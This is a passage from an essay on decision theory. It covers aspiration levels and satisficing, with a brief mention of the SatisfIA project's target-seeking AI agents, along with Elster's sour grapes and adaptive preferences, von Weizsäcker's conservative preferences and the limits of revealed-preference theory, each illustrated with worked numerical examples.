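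For example, suppose a shopkeeper can charge anything from $10 to $30, and would make a profit of 40 at $10, 90 at $20 and 50 at $30. Similarity falls in a straight line from 1 for identical prices to 0 for prices $20 apart. Her aspiration level stays at 100 to simplify the arithmetic. She tries $10 first and falls short by 60. Half of that shortfall counts against $20 and none of it against $30, so she moves to $30, where she falls short by 50. The scores are now −60 for $10, −50 for $30 and −½ × 60 − ½ × 50 = −55 for $20. She stays at $30, and after another shortfall of 50 the scores are −60 for $10, −100 for $30 and −80 for $20, so she goes back to $10. The score for $20 is always the average of the scores for $10 and $30, so it can never beat the better of them, and she never discovers that $20 is the most profitable price.

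In an earlier version, *A note on case-based optimization with a non-degenerate similarity function*, Guerdjikova found that the agent settles on the best of the options at the edge, which may be far from the best overall. The 2008 paper restores the original result by adding convex regions to the similarity function and modifying the rule for adjusting aspirations. Convexity makes similarity drop steeply at first, so a failure at one price has little effect on how the agent judges the others. With a sufficiently convex function, the agent can come as close to optimal behaviour as we like.

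### Targets with several parts

So far the agent has had one number to aim at. Simon also considered someone who compares jobs by salary, climate, pleasantness and prestige but cannot convert these into a common unit. She can set a separate aspiration level for each and call a job satisfactory if it meets them all.

Reinhard Selten, at first with Heinz Sauermann in 1962, developed this idea into aspiration adaptation theory. The agent has several goals that she can't weigh against one another, and a target for each. If her present targets are feasible together, she raises the most urgent one that can still go up by a step. If they are not, she lowers one of them. She stops raising her targets when no further step up is feasible.

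Suppose a job-seeker cares about pay and free time. One job pays $40,000 and leaves her 20 free hours a week, and another pays $30,000 and leaves her 30. She begins with targets of $30,000 and 20 hours, which both jobs meet. If pay is more urgent, she raises the pay target to $40,000 and takes the first job. If free time is more urgent, she raises the free-time target to 30 hours and takes the second. Either way, her final targets are as high as her constraints allow, in the sense that she can't raise one without lowering the other. Since both jobs can satisfy this condition, it doesn't single out one as best. Unlike the woman with the utility function, this job-seeker may be unable to say which job she prefers overall.

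Di Cagno, Galliera and colleagues (2016), in *(Sub) Optimality and (Non) Optimal Satisficing in Risky Decision Experiments*, used the same condition to define optimal satisficing in an experiment with 298 participants at Luiss University in Rome. Each participant divided an endowment e between a safe bond with a repayment rate c and a risky asset, and won either €14 or €4. If she put i into the asset, her chance of winning €14 was (e − i)(c + i) in a boom, capped at 1, and (e − i)c in a slump, when she lost the risky investment. Each participant faced 18 versions of the task twice, and some had to state one target probability for the boom and another for the slump.

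With e = 2 and c = 0.4, an investment of 0.5 makes the €14 certain in a boom and gives a 60% chance of it in a slump. Targets of 100% and 60% are therefore feasible, but the second is too low, because cutting the investment to about 0.14 keeps the €14 certain in a boom and raises the chance in a slump to about 75%. Below 0.14, raising the chance in a slump lowers the chance in a boom, so a target of 77% in a slump means accepting about 90% in a boom. Any pair of targets along this trade-off is optimal in the sense Di Cagno and colleagues define. The payment rule gave participants a reason to set their targets as high as their investment allowed, but no higher. If a participant's investment met her target for the scenario that occurred, she won €14 with the probability she had named, even if the investment would have supported a higher one. If it fell short even slightly, she had no chance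 of the €14.

SatisfIA is a research project on AI agents that pursue targets instead of maximising. In its simplest design, the agent has to make the expected value of some total exactly equal to a target. It first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could achieve. If its model of the world is correct, it can meet any target in that range and none outside it.

The project's example is an agent that shops for apples. At the market it can buy three or six. If it walks, it is sure to arrive, so it can expect anything from 3 to 6 apples. Public transport gets it there in time with a probability of only 2/3, which gives a range from 2 to 4. It can also stay at home and get none. No option gives an expected 8. Suppose it takes public transport with a target of 3, halfway between 2 and 4. If it arrives, it moves its target to 4.5, halfway between 3 and 6, and tosses a coin to decide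 between three apples and six. Averaged over arriving and not arriving, it expects 2/3 × 4.5 = 3 apples, as required. The target changes during the trip to match what is still attainable, while the expected total for the whole trip stays the same. The agent can't meet this exact target by getting as many apples as possible, whereas Armstrong's satisficer could, because it only needed to reach a minimum.

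### Targets out of reach and effort

An unreachable target may also change how hard someone tries. Genicot and Ray, in *Aspirations and Inequality* (2017), consider parents who invest in their children's future wealth and get extra satisfaction from any wealth above an aspiration level. An aspiration somewhat above a family's present standard of living encourages parents to invest, but a much higher one can frustrate them and lead them to invest less.

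The reason is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that a mother who leaves her child wealth x, with an aspiration of a, gets

0.4x − x²/100 + max(x − a, 0).

The first term is her ordinary satisfaction, the second is her sacrifice, and the third is the extra satisfaction from passing the target. If she ignores the target, her best choice is x = 20, which is worth 4. If she goes past it, her best choice is x = 70, which is worth 49 − a. With an aspiration of 40, she compares 9 with 4 and aims for 70. With an aspiration of 50, she compares −1 with 4 and saves only enough to leave 20, as if she had no aspiration. She could have reached 50, but it was no longer worth the sacrifice. In this example, every target below 45 has the same effect. If the extra satisfaction grew more slowly the further she went past the target, she would invest more as the target rose, until she gave up.

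If a constraint made the mother's target impossible to reach, the third term would be 0 for everything she could do, so it would not affect her decision, just as the surgeon's 100 does not affect the maximiser's. The mother gets a bonus for reaching her target and loses nothing extra by missing it. The agency worker, whose target was fixed at 100, instead counted every shortfall against the job that produced it, and so kept moving from job to job.

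Even when people react to a shortfall, they may not try something new. In the model in *Aspiration Levels and Exploration Exploitation*, a decision maker with a higher target but no greater inclination to explore may choose the options that have performed best more often. Missing the target is then associated with less experimentation. Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent experiments more when she misses her target, and her eventual success depends on this.

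### Experiments

Laboratory evidence on how people adjust their targets is thin. Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, tested how people use past cases, but not whether they adjust a target. Their 133 student subjects each played a monopolist deciding how much to produce in 30 unrelated markets. For each market, a subject saw four past cases, one for each quantity she could choose, with the profit and five market conditions shown as coloured symbols. Some subjects also saw the current market's conditions, so they could judge which past cases resembled it. Some learned their profit after every market, others only at the end.

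To predict the choices, Grosskopf and colleagues set the aspiration level at 0 and measured similarity by the share of the five conditions that matched. The alternative was a simple rule: choose the quantity that had earned the highest profit in the four cases. The table shows the calculation for their example market and adds the scores for an aspiration level of 4,020, the average of the four profits.

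| Past case | Profit | Matching conditions | Score, aspiration 0 | Score, aspiration 4,020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2,380 | 3 of 5 | 1,428 | −984 |
| Second (100 units) | 3,880 | 3 of 5 | 2,328 | −84 |
| Third (150 units) | 5,580 | 1 of 5 | 1,116 | 312 |
| Fourth | 4,240 | 1 of 5 | 848 | 44 |

The subject should produce 100 units if the target is 0 and 150 units if it is 4,020. She prefers more profit to less in both cases, and only the target differs.

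Among the 33 subjects who saw the current conditions and had to wait for their results, the theory with a target of 0 did better than chance for 32 and predicted more than half of the choices for 13. The highest-profit rule did better than chance for 20 and predicted more than half of the choices for 3. When subjects saw their profits immediately, the two did about equally well. Grosskopf and colleagues then repeated the analysis with the average profit as the target. The theory no longer predicted more than two-thirds of anyone's choices, whereas with a target of 0 it had done so for 12 of the 72 subjects who saw the current conditions. This is not clear evidence against people aiming at the average, because the new predictions often coincided with those of the highest-profit rule, as they do in the table. Grosskopf and colleagues concluded that only a different design could distinguish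 between aspiration levels.

Their subjects also had little reason to carry a target from one market to the next, since the markets were unrelated. Repeated choices come closer to Gilboa and Schmeidler's setting. Ossadnik, Wilmsmann and Niemann (2013), in *Experimental evidence on case-based decision theory*, compared the theory with reinforcement learning, in which people simply repeat what has worked well, and with classical rules for choice under uncertainty. Grosskopf and colleagues cite the results as support for the case-based theory, but support for the theory as a whole is not direct evidence that people adjust their targets by averaging. In Caplin and colleagues' search experiment, students showed little sign of lowering their thresholds as time ran out.

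An experimenter can ask for the target instead of inferring it. In *Satisficing search versus aspiration adaptation in sales competition* (2011), participants played one of two sellers in a market, and stated how much profit they wanted and what they expected the other seller to do. In the first phase, a participant whose plan could not deliver the profit she wanted had to change something. She could choose a different sales level, which corresponds to Simon's search for another option, or lower her target. She could also revise her belief about the other seller, which could make the same target look attainable.

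## Do people stop wanting what they cannot have?

Lowering a target doesn't change how an agent ranks the options, but the fox in the fable changes his ranking when he can't reach the grapes. The social theorist Jon Elster wrote the standard analysis of this kind of change, first in a 1982 essay called *Sour Grapes* and then in the book of the same name.

### The drive and the plan

Elster thinks that a person frustrated by wanting a great many things she can't possibly get may lose some of her wants without deciding to. His example of such a mechanism is the reduction of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger's term for how people ease the discomfort of clashing attitudes. A drive produces the change, which happens "behind my back", as Elster puts it.

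Elster supports the idea of a drive with the opposite case, in which someone always wants what she hasn't got. She prefers London while she lives in Paris, and Paris while she lives in London. Nobody would choose such preferences, so Elster concludes that only a perverse drive could explain them. This is a fair reason to think that drives can shape preferences, though it leaves open whether one is at work in the fox.

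A person can also notice that she is frustrated, understand why, and set out to change what she wants. Elster calls this character planning and associates it with the Stoics, the Buddhists and Spinoza. It begins with a second-order desire, a desire about which desires to have. Elster expects that a planner can fit her wants exactly to her possibilities, whereas the drive tends to overshoot and leave people meeker than they need to be. The planner tries to make the open options look better, while the drive usually makes the closed one look worse. For example, a man in an imperfect marriage can learn to appreciate his wife instead of dwelling on the faults of the women who turned him down.

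In the four-job example, the drive might lower surgeon from 100 to 20, below even driving at 30. A planner might instead raise teaching from 70 to 95. But Mongin (1991) points out in *Rational Choice Theory Considered as Psychology and Moral Philosophy* that it may be impossible to tell from a utility function which of these processes took place. Suppose one woman raises all three open jobs by 25, which gives 100, 95, 75 and 55, and another lowers surgeon by 25, which gives 75, 70, 50 and 30. The gaps are the same in both lists (5, 20 and 20), and since the zero point is arbitrary, the two lists represent the same preferences. Elster accepts that one generally has to look at how the want was formed.

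Two other processes are easy to confuse with the fox's. One is wishful thinking, which changes how a person sees her situation and leaves her values alone. Someone who misses a promotion may decide that his superiors fear his ability, in which case he has misjudged the facts, or that the top job isn't worth having, in which case his preferences have moved. (If he takes up sailing to make use of the free time, he is planning his character.)

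Learning can look like adaptation. A farm labourer who dreads the city may come to like it once he lives there, either because he now knows what it offers or because he has resigned himself to it. Elster suggests telling these apart by sending him back to the country. If he has only adapted, he should come to prefer the country again, whereas a preference based on what he learned should last. Elster admits that the test isn't perfect, since a preference can also last because of addiction.

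### A rule against reversals

Since people can rarely observe how a want was formed, Elster tentatively offers a condition that needs only the preferences before and after. Let S₁ and S₂ be two feasible sets, and write x P₁ y if the agent strictly prefers x to y when her feasible set is S₁, and x P₂ y if she does when it is S₂. Her preferences are autonomous, meaning roughly that they are her own and her circumstances have not simply imposed them, only if there is no pair x and y for which

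x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Elster allows a strict preference between two outcomes to become indifference, and indifference to become a strict preference, but he does not allow a strict preference to reverse. This applies even to outcomes that are no longer feasible. He sees good reasons for the changes he allows, since someone who has lost access to two options no longer needs to distinguish finely between them, while someone who has gained access to two options does.

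Suppose all four jobs were once open to the woman and surgery then closed. The first row gives her original utilities.

| Change after surgery closes | Surgeon | Teacher | Clerk | Driver | Pairs reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 50 | 30 | None |
| Surgeon falls a little | 75 | 70 | 50 | 30 | None |
| Surgeon falls to a tie | 70 | 70 | 50 | 30 | None |
| Surgeon falls below teacher | 60 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Surgeon and teacher |
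| Surgeon falls below everything | 20 | 70 | 50 | 30 | Surgeon and each of the others |
| Teacher rises past surgeon | 100 | 110 | 50 | 30 | Surgeon and teacher |

A woman who has only lowered her aspiration level stays in the first row and meets the condition. Elster would expect the tie from a successful Stoic, who no longer minds which of the two jobs she has. In the last row, the woman has changed her wants by coming to think more highly of teaching, perhaps deliberately, and she still fails the condition.

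The test can also be too lenient. In the second row, a drive may have lowered her score for surgery by 25 points without her noticing, but she still passes because the order of her options has not changed.

Elster's own example of a violation is a man who, while free, would rather be a civilian than a prisoner in a concentration camp, and rather a prisoner than a guard. Once he is a prisoner in the camp and can no longer be a civilian, he ranks guard first, civilian second and prisoner last. He has reversed his preferences between guard and prisoner and between guard and civilian. But an honest change of mind would also break the rule. If the woman spent a month in an operating theatre and found the work tedious, she could have good reason to move surgeon below teacher.

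Elster also treats a person's ranking something she cannot have first as evidence that her wants are her own. The more her wants go beyond her feasible set, the less likely the set is to have shaped them. So if a woman still ranks surgery first when she cannot become a surgeon, that is some evidence that her liking for teaching is her own too. If her favourite job is one she can have, we may suspect adaptation, though she may have wanted to teach since she was six.

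### What has changed in the fox?

When the fox calls the grapes sour, he may have changed his beliefs or his tastes. In his preface to *Sour Grapes*, the philosopher Richard Holton remarks that the example in the title is slightly inaccurate, because the grapes aren't sour and the fox is therefore mistaken about them. He wouldn't be mistaken if he had just stopped wanting them.

Suppose that ripe grapes are worth 10 to him, sour ones −5, and walking away 0. At first he thinks it 90% likely that they are ripe, so eating them is worth

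0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−5) = 8.5.

If failure makes him think the chance is only 20%, the value falls to

0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2.

If his beliefs stay the same but ripe grapes are now worth −1 to him, eating is worth

0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−5) = −1.4.

Either fox would turn the grapes down. If a bunch fell at their feet and both could tell it was ripe, the first would eat it, because it would be worth 10 to him, but the second would still refuse. A third fox might say "sour" only to save face, without having changed his beliefs or his tastes. He would take the grapes as soon as he could reach them and nobody was looking.

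A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that an agent has stopped wanting something. Hill (2007), in *Three Analyses of Sour Grapes*, compares three formal models of the phenomenon by how well they relate an agent's decisions in different situations, which he sees as the difficulty. He thinks the theories of preference change that logicians had recently produced do not give a firm understanding of adaptive preferences. The foxes show why a model must cover more than one situation, because they can be told apart only in the second, when the grapes are on the ground.

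### Experiments on unlikely and failed goals

Kay, Jimenez and Jost (2002), in *Sour Grapes, Sweet Lemons, and the Anticipatory Rationalization of the Status Quo*, looked for the effect in people waiting for an outcome they had not brought about. Just before the 2000 American presidential election, they surveyed 288 Democrats, Republicans and nonpartisans. They varied how likely each respondent thought a win by George W. Bush or Al Gore was, then asked how desirable each result would be. Partisans rated both the candidate they supported and the one they opposed (a "sweet lemon") as more desirable when his chances looked better and less desirable when they looked worse.

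Across their two studies, Kay and colleagues found the adjustment only where the event engaged people's motives, which fits Elster's emphasis on frustration. If respondents had simply taken a candidate's good prospects as a sign of merit, people with no stake in the result should have adjusted their ratings too. This finding is weaker evidence that anyone's ranking changed, because a Democrat can think somewhat better of Bush and still rank Gore above him. A shift in ratings may take someone no further than the second row of the table above.

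Sjåstad, Baumeister and Ent (2020), in *Greener Grass or Sour Grapes?*, gave people good or bad feedback on a first attempt at a task and asked how happy a top score in a later round would make them. Those given bad feedback expected less happiness from a top score. But when they did get one, it made them just as happy as it made the others. The bad feedback had lowered only their forecast, so they resemble the fox with the mistaken belief more than the fox who has lost his taste for grapes.

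An older line of experiments examines how choosing affects people's preferences. A participant rates several items, chooses between two that she rated about equally, and then rates everything again. The chosen item's rating tends to rise and the rejected one's to fall, and psychologists took this as a sign that people justify their choices to themselves. Chen and Risen objected that the same pattern can appear when nobody's preferences change.

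The reason is that ratings are noisy. Suppose a woman's real liking is 6 for one print and 4 for another, but she first rates both at 5. The experimenter picks this pair because the ratings match. She takes the print she likes more, and when she rates them again, her ratings are, on average, 6 and 4. They have moved two points apart although she likes each print as much as before. Her choice reflected a difference in liking that already existed but that her first ratings missed.

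An experimenter can remove this artefact by having a second group rate the items twice before choosing. Noise affects both groups in the same way, so if the ratings spread further in the group that chose before the second rating, choosing must have contributed. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them*, pooled experiments free of the artefact and still found an effect of choice.

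Another method misleads participants about what they chose. Johansson, Hall and Chater (2012), in *Preference Change through Choice*, connect preference change with their work on choice blindness, in which an experimenter secretly swaps the option a person picked for the one she rejected. Many people miss the swap and explain a choice they never made. If someone later favours the swapped item, her earlier liking can't explain this, because she had turned the item down. Johansson and colleagues also note the obvious limit that no amount of experimental manipulation would get people to prefer a death sentence.

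The objection about noise doesn't apply to the election survey, because the experimenters set the likelihoods themselves. Experiments on choosing are more relevant to the would-be surgeon's neighbour, who refused a surgical post and may have thought less of surgery ever since. They have little relevance to the would-be surgeon herself, because she never turned surgery down.

Psychologists have also found that some people want a thing more when it is forbidden. A smoking ban might lead smokers to see the ban's good side, or it might make cigarettes more attractive to them. So we can't take even the direction of the change for granted.

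Elster draws on *The American Soldier*, a large study of the United States Army in the Second World War. It found that soldiers were more frustrated with the promotion system in branches where promotion was common than in branches where it was rare. The sociologist Robert Merton attributed this to excessive hopes, because soldiers who saw others promoted expected promotion themselves. Elster suggests that soldiers may have stopped wanting promotion where it was rare, and that better prospects allowed soldiers to want it. Both explanations fit the finding, and choosing between them would require separately measuring what the soldiers expected and what they wanted.

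### Satisfied preferences as a measure of welfare

As Holton reads him, Elster makes two objections to utilitarianism. If wants adapt without limit, whatever a government does will satisfy them, so the theory gives the government no guidance. It also seems wrong to treat satisfying an adapted want as good enough, because the fox would have been better off with the grapes.

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. Call pre-industrial society x, industrial society as it turned out y, and a more generous industrial society z. He assumes that people in x like x best, and that industrialisation raises their wants so that in y they rank z first, y second and x last. These invented totals of utility fit his assumptions:

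| Preferences | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Industrial | 40 | 85 | 95 |

A utilitarian who uses only rankings cannot choose between x and y, since x ranks higher by the first set of preferences and y by the second. A utilitarian who can add up satisfaction recommends staying in x, because people in x have a satisfaction of 100 and people in y have 85. Elster finds this unacceptable because he thinks people who have come to want more have gained autonomy, and that this must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. He argues that we shouldn't want people to tranquillise themselves by adapting, just as we don't want to solve social problems with tranquillisers.

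Elster concedes that if people's frustration after industrialisation came from unrealistic expectations, a utilitarian could discount it as irrational and might then approve of industrialisation. He doubts this reply but doesn't claim to have refuted it.

Mongin finds a different problem. People in Elster's story strictly prefer x to y before industrialisation and y to x afterwards. Elster's condition forbids this reversal, yet he counts the change as a gain in autonomy. He can still appeal to his other sign, since in y, people's first choice is z, which they cannot have. But then a reversal is only a warning that something may have gone wrong. Mongin also wonders whether people could evaluate a society that didn't yet exist. Shoppers can plausibly rank goods they can't afford, but it is harder to suppose that a weaver in 1750 had a view about a fairer version of Manchester in 1850.

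Elster defines autonomy only negatively, as whatever remains once we set aside wants with a disreputable history. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) argues that this is circular, because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which histories are disreputable. Colburn then examines Elster's contrast between sour grapes and character planning. Both have causes, so that can't be the difference. Nor can the problem with sour grapes be that it is unconscious, because hunger and sleepiness are usually unconscious in origin too, and nobody thinks a wish for dinner is less one's own for that.

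Colburn gives most attention to the idea that planners act on second-order desires. But oppression can produce second-order desires too. He takes an example from the philosopher Marilyn Friedman, of a wife whose upbringing has taught her to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires. It is far from clear that acting on the second-order desire would make her more autonomous.

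Colburn proposes that adaptation involves covert influence, meaning that the agent is necessarily unaware of the true explanation of her preference. If the fox saw that he dislikes the grapes because they hang too high, he couldn't go on disliking them for their taste. Character planning is never covert in this way, so it can leave a person's autonomy intact or even strengthen it. On this account, a woman who says "I couldn't be a surgeon, so I taught myself to love teaching" knows why she has her preference. Colburn's account explains the moral difference between adaptation and character planning better than Elster's does, but it makes adaptation hard to detect, since by definition the person can't report it.

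Some philosophers doubt that adaptation is a defect. In *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999), Sandven denies that adjusting one's wants to what is possible is fundamentally at odds with autonomy or rationality. One can also argue that people should judge their own adapted preferences. Ordinary preferences give us reasons to act, even if other reasons can outweigh them, and what was available has influenced most of what we want. On this view, if the woman reflects on her preference for teaching and endorses it, it gives her as good a reason to act as any other preference, whatever its origin.

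It is hard to say how much reflection to require. Without any standard, a person could endorse circular preferences, but nobody could meet a standard of full information about every alternative. A critic can also argue that someone with great talents who aims very low to avoid disappointment is wasting her life, even if she endorses every step.

Dorsey argues, more radically, that adaptation is not the real problem. Two invented cases make this plausible. A pianist who loses a finger comes to prefer composing, and few people would think her new preference counts for less. An heiress with every option open to her wants only to serve a husband who despises her, because her parents taught her to. Her preference troubles us even though no constraint on her options shaped it. Since the pianist's preference is adaptive and doesn't trouble us, adaptation can't be what troubles us about the heiress.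 Still, knowing that a preference is adaptive can be useful evidence, because it gives us a reason to ask what the person would want if she had grown up with more choices.

In her *Introduction* to a collection on preferences and well-being, Olsaretti (2010) observes that those who think a life goes better the more of the person's preferences are satisfied often exclude malformed or adaptive preferences. This deals with cases like the fox who stops wanting the grapes he cannot reach, but defenders of the theory must still say which preferences are malformed.

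### Preferences that resist change

The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses "adaptive preferences" in another sense and comes close to the opposite conclusion. Elster argues that adaptive preferences make it hard to judge welfare by what people prefer, whereas *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (von Weizsäcker 2013) argues that they make such judgements possible when preferences can change.

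In von Weizsäcker's model, preferences depend on what a person actually consumes, while those of Elster's fox depend on what he could get. Preferences are adaptive in this model if people tend to resist a change but, once it has happened, get used to their new position and resist leaving it. An economist who measures progress by such preferences is using a standard that changes with the thing being measured. Von Weizsäcker replies that the standard may still be useful if we know how it changes.

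He looks at improvement sequences, in which each step is an improvement by the preferences the person has when she takes it. The danger is that these steps could lead her back to where she started. Suppose the woman values driving at 30 and teaching at 70, and adds 30 to whichever job she holds. As a driver she values driving at 60 and teaching at 70, so she moves. As a teacher she values teaching at 100 and driving at 30, so she stays. She changes jobs only if the new job's value, before the added 30, exceeds the old one's by more than 30. That value rises with every move, so she can never return to a job she has left.

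Suppose instead that she craves novelty, so she values whichever job she holds 30 points less. Teaching is worth 40 to her while she teaches, so she prefers the clerk's job at 50. Once she becomes a clerk, she values that job at 20 and wants to go back to teaching at 70. She would keep switching for as long as she could, and would regard each move as an improvement.

Elster retells an earlier example of von Weizsäcker's in which such a person ruins himself. He holds two goods and always wants more of whichever he has less of. He moves from (½, 3/2) to (¾, ½), then to (¼, ¾), then to (3/8, ¼). Each move gives him more of the scarcer good, but his total holding falls from 2 to 1¼, then to 1, then to 5/8.

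Von Weizsäcker proves that adaptive (conservative) preferences rule out circular sequences of improvements, provided the preferences are also continuous, never satiated and regular in a technical sense. He also proves a partial converse. If no improvement sequence is circular, and what a person buys in the long run on a given budget doesn't depend on her initial preferences, then her preferences are adaptive. There is also a fixed function V, which he calls a quasi-utility function, such that V(y) > V(x) indicates that a series of improvements can take her from x to y.

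V gives economists a fixed standard even though preferences change. The example of four jobs has too few options to show this properly. A clerk who values her own job at 80 would refuse teaching at 70, although teaching's original number is higher than that of her own job. The theorems deal with baskets of goods, whose quantities can change in smaller steps.

Von Weizsäcker also assumes that people would rather have their real income rise in a series of steps than stay the same, even knowing that their preferences will change along the way. He can therefore approve of a new product that most people would have rejected beforehand but are glad of afterwards. In Elster's example of the Industrial Revolution, he could ask whether a path of accepted improvements led from x to y, and whether any led from y back to x.

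The result is elegant, but whether people have such preferences is an empirical matter. Von Weizsäcker offers the success of Western societies as "proof" (the quotation marks are his) and leaves much of the psychology to later research. His theorems also don't address Elster's worry about autonomy, since a servant might welcome each step in a series of improvements and still have wants that her employers taught her.

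### Reopening the surgeon's job

The most direct way to find out whether the would-be surgeon has stopped wanting to be a surgeon is to make that career available again. Suppose her tremor is cured and a hospital offers to train her at its own expense. If she is a maximiser with her original utility function, she values being a surgeon at 100 and staying at the school at 70, so she leaves the school. If her ranking has changed and she now values being a surgeon at 20, she declines.

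A satisficer who is content at 70 may never find out that the surgical job has reopened. Her current job meets her standard, so she has no reason to read the hospital's advertisements, and to an observer she looks like the woman who no longer wants to do surgery. Reopening the job in two stages, first with a public announcement and then with a direct offer, helps to tell them apart. If she ignores the announcement but accepts the offer, she had stopped looking but still preferred surgery. If she responds to neither the announcement nor the offer, she may have changed her ranking, or she may be a satisficer so strict that she won't trade one satisfactory job for another.

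The offer also has to be for the same outcome she once ranked first. Becoming a surgeon at 25, with a whole career ahead, is a different prospect from becoming one at 50 after ten years of night shifts. If retraining and leaving her pupils take 35 points off the value of the move, leaving 65, a maximiser stays in teaching, which is worth 70, although she would still rather have been a surgeon all along. She might also refuse because she doubts the offer is genuine.

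Her years as a teacher can affect her answer in other ways. She may have learned of merits in teaching that she couldn't have known about before, or she may have the attachment to the familiar that von Weizsäcker describes. Or she may refuse to retrain because she needs to believe that the years were well spent. In a more extreme case, a senior leader of the Irish Republican Army said in 1978 that its years of violence had achieved virtually nothing, but that the movement couldn't give up and admit that its dead had died for nothing.

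Acceptance is also hard to interpret. Elster holds that adaptive preferences are reversible, so her ranking may have changed when she lost the option of surgery and changed back when she regained it. In that case the offer meant to test her preference has restored it, and her acceptance doesn't show that she wanted surgery in the years between. An observer who wants to know about those years should ask for her ranking before she hears of the offer. If she ranks surgery last on Monday and accepts the post on Friday, either her preference came back with the option or she wasn't candid on Monday.

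## Can there be a preference that no choice could ever show?

While surgery is closed to the woman, her choices between jobs cannot show where she ranks it, so an observer has to ask her or look at other evidence. Some economists have tried to do without such evidence. *Revealed-Preference Theory* (Hausman 2011) quotes Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who treat "utility maximization" and "choice" as synonyms. If they are right, it is hard to see what could make it true that someone who never gets to choose surgery ranks it first.

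### The principle and its consistency condition

An economist who follows the principle of revealed preference sees someone take x when she could have had y, and concludes that she likes x at least as much as y. For this to work, her choices have to be consistent. Let a menu be any feasible set she might face, and write c(A) for what she takes from menu A. Economists call the condition independence of irrelevant alternatives:

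if A ⊆ B and c(B) ∈ A, then c(A) = c(B).

If the woman takes teaching when all three jobs are open, she must still take it when driving drops out. Suppose she switches to the clerk's job instead. Rubinstein and Salant point out that her choice then depends on how someone puts the question. She teaches if asked to pick from all three, but becomes a clerk if asked first whether she wants to drive and then to choose between the other two.

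If an economist knows what a person would choose from every possible menu of the options, the condition holds exactly when some ranking explains all her choices. The condition rules out circular choices. Suppose she chose teacher over clerk, clerk over driver, and driver over teacher. Whichever job she chose from all three, she would have rejected it in one of the pairs, so her choices would violate the condition.

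A ranking that fits someone's choices may not be the one in her head. Rubinstein and Salant imagine a man who knows what would make him happy but, because of some mental fault or a bad rule of thumb, always does whatever makes him least happy. His choices are consistent, but an economist who assumed they showed what he wanted would get his wants exactly backwards. The satisficer who takes the clerk's job because she hears of it first is a less extreme case. So the principle also needs the assumption that people take what they like best.

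### Outcomes that are in no menu

Even with that assumption, nobody can learn from a person's choices where she ranks an outcome she can never choose. Suppose the outcome z is in no menu she faces, and take two rankings that differ only in where they place z. Both put the members of each menu in the same order, so they have the same best member and predict the same choice. Her choices therefore can't be evidence for one ranking over the other.

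If she ranks n other outcomes without ties, z can go in any of n + 1 places, just as surgeon can go in any of four places among the three other jobs. Adding more open jobs to the record only adds places where surgeon might go. Gambles that give z zero probability don't help either, because u(z) doesn't affect their expected utilities and could be 100, 20 or −1,000.

An economist is much better off when people do choose an option but nobody records the choice. Kono, Saito and Sandroni (2026), in *Random Utility with Unobservable Alternatives*, study this problem with the random utility model, in which people rank the options differently and each person takes the best one available. In one example, an analyst can work out from company revenues how many commuters take the bus or train, but can't tell how many walk and how many drive. The following figures are invented and leave out the train.

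| Ways to travel | Share taking the bus |
|---|---|
| Bus or driving | 50% |
| Bus or walking | 70% |
| Bus, driving or walking | 35% |

In the area with all three options, 65% of people don't take the bus. Researchers often group walking and driving as a single "outside option", in which case they could conclude only that between 0 and 65% of people drive.

The other two rows narrow this down. Where nobody can drive, 70% take the bus, but where driving is also possible, only 35% do. The 35% who make up the difference must drive, since they prefer the bus to walking. By the same reasoning, at least 15% walk, because the bus share drops from 50% to 35% when walking becomes possible. The remaining 15% like the bus least and might drive or walk. So between 35% and 50% drive, between 15% and 30% walk, and driving is more popular than walking. This assumes that the mix of rankings is the same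 in the three areas.

In an earlier version, *Axiomatization of Random Utility Model with Unobservable Alternatives* (2023), Kono and colleagues tried the method on data from an experiment in which 141 people chose from every subset of five lotteries, six times each. They hid the choice frequencies for two of the lotteries and calculated limits on the frequencies for one of them. The limits were much narrower than those from the outside-option approach, especially for large menus. Some of the true frequencies fell slightly outside these limits because the participants' choices didn't quite fit the random utility model.

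The method works because people could choose to walk or drive. It can't recover anyone's ranking of an outcome that nobody can choose. Surgery is an intermediate case because this woman can't choose it but others can. If 40% of people who could be either a surgeon or a teacher became surgeons, an economist might put the chance that she ranks surgery above teaching at 40%. But that estimate is inferred from other people's choices and assumes that her wants are unrelated to her constraint. If people tend to lose interest in what they can't have, 40% is too high.

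### Two people who cannot choose where they meet

Games supply preferences that the players' choices don't reveal even when every outcome is possible. In an example of Rubinstein and Salant's, two players each choose an action, a or b, and both rank the outcomes

(a, a) ≻ (b, b) ≻ (a, b) ∼ (b, a),

where the first letter is the first player's action, ≻ means "is better than" and ∼ means "is as good as". Suppose that Ines and Tom have lost touch for the day and each has to go to the beach (a) or the library (b), hoping to find the other there. They would both like best to meet at the beach and next best to meet at the library, and if they miss each other it doesn't matter who is where.

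Meeting in either place is an equilibrium, since neither of them gains by going elsewhere alone. If Tom is at the beach, Ines is in effect choosing between (a, a) and (b, a). If he is at the library, she is choosing between (a, b) and (b, b). She can never choose between (a, a) and (b, b), because she would have to move Tom as well as herself.

Her behaviour when she is unsure where Tom is doesn't settle the matter either. The table gives two sets of utilities for her. In the second, she worries whenever Tom is at the beach, because he swims out too far, and this lowers the utility of each outcome in which he goes there by 2.

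| Outcome (Ines, Tom) | Utility without worry | Utility with worry |
|---|---|---|
| Beach, beach | 2 | 0 |
| Library, beach | 0 | −2 |
| Beach, library | 0 | 0 |
| Library, library | 1 | 1 |

Let p be the probability she gives to Tom's being at the beach. The expected gain from going there herself, instead of to the library, is

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

in both columns. Either way, she goes to the beach if p is more than one third. Yet without the worry she would rather they met at the beach, and with it she would rather they met at the library. If we change Tom's utilities in the same way, the same behaviour fits two games, one in which both of them are better off meeting at the beach and one in which both are better off meeting at the library.

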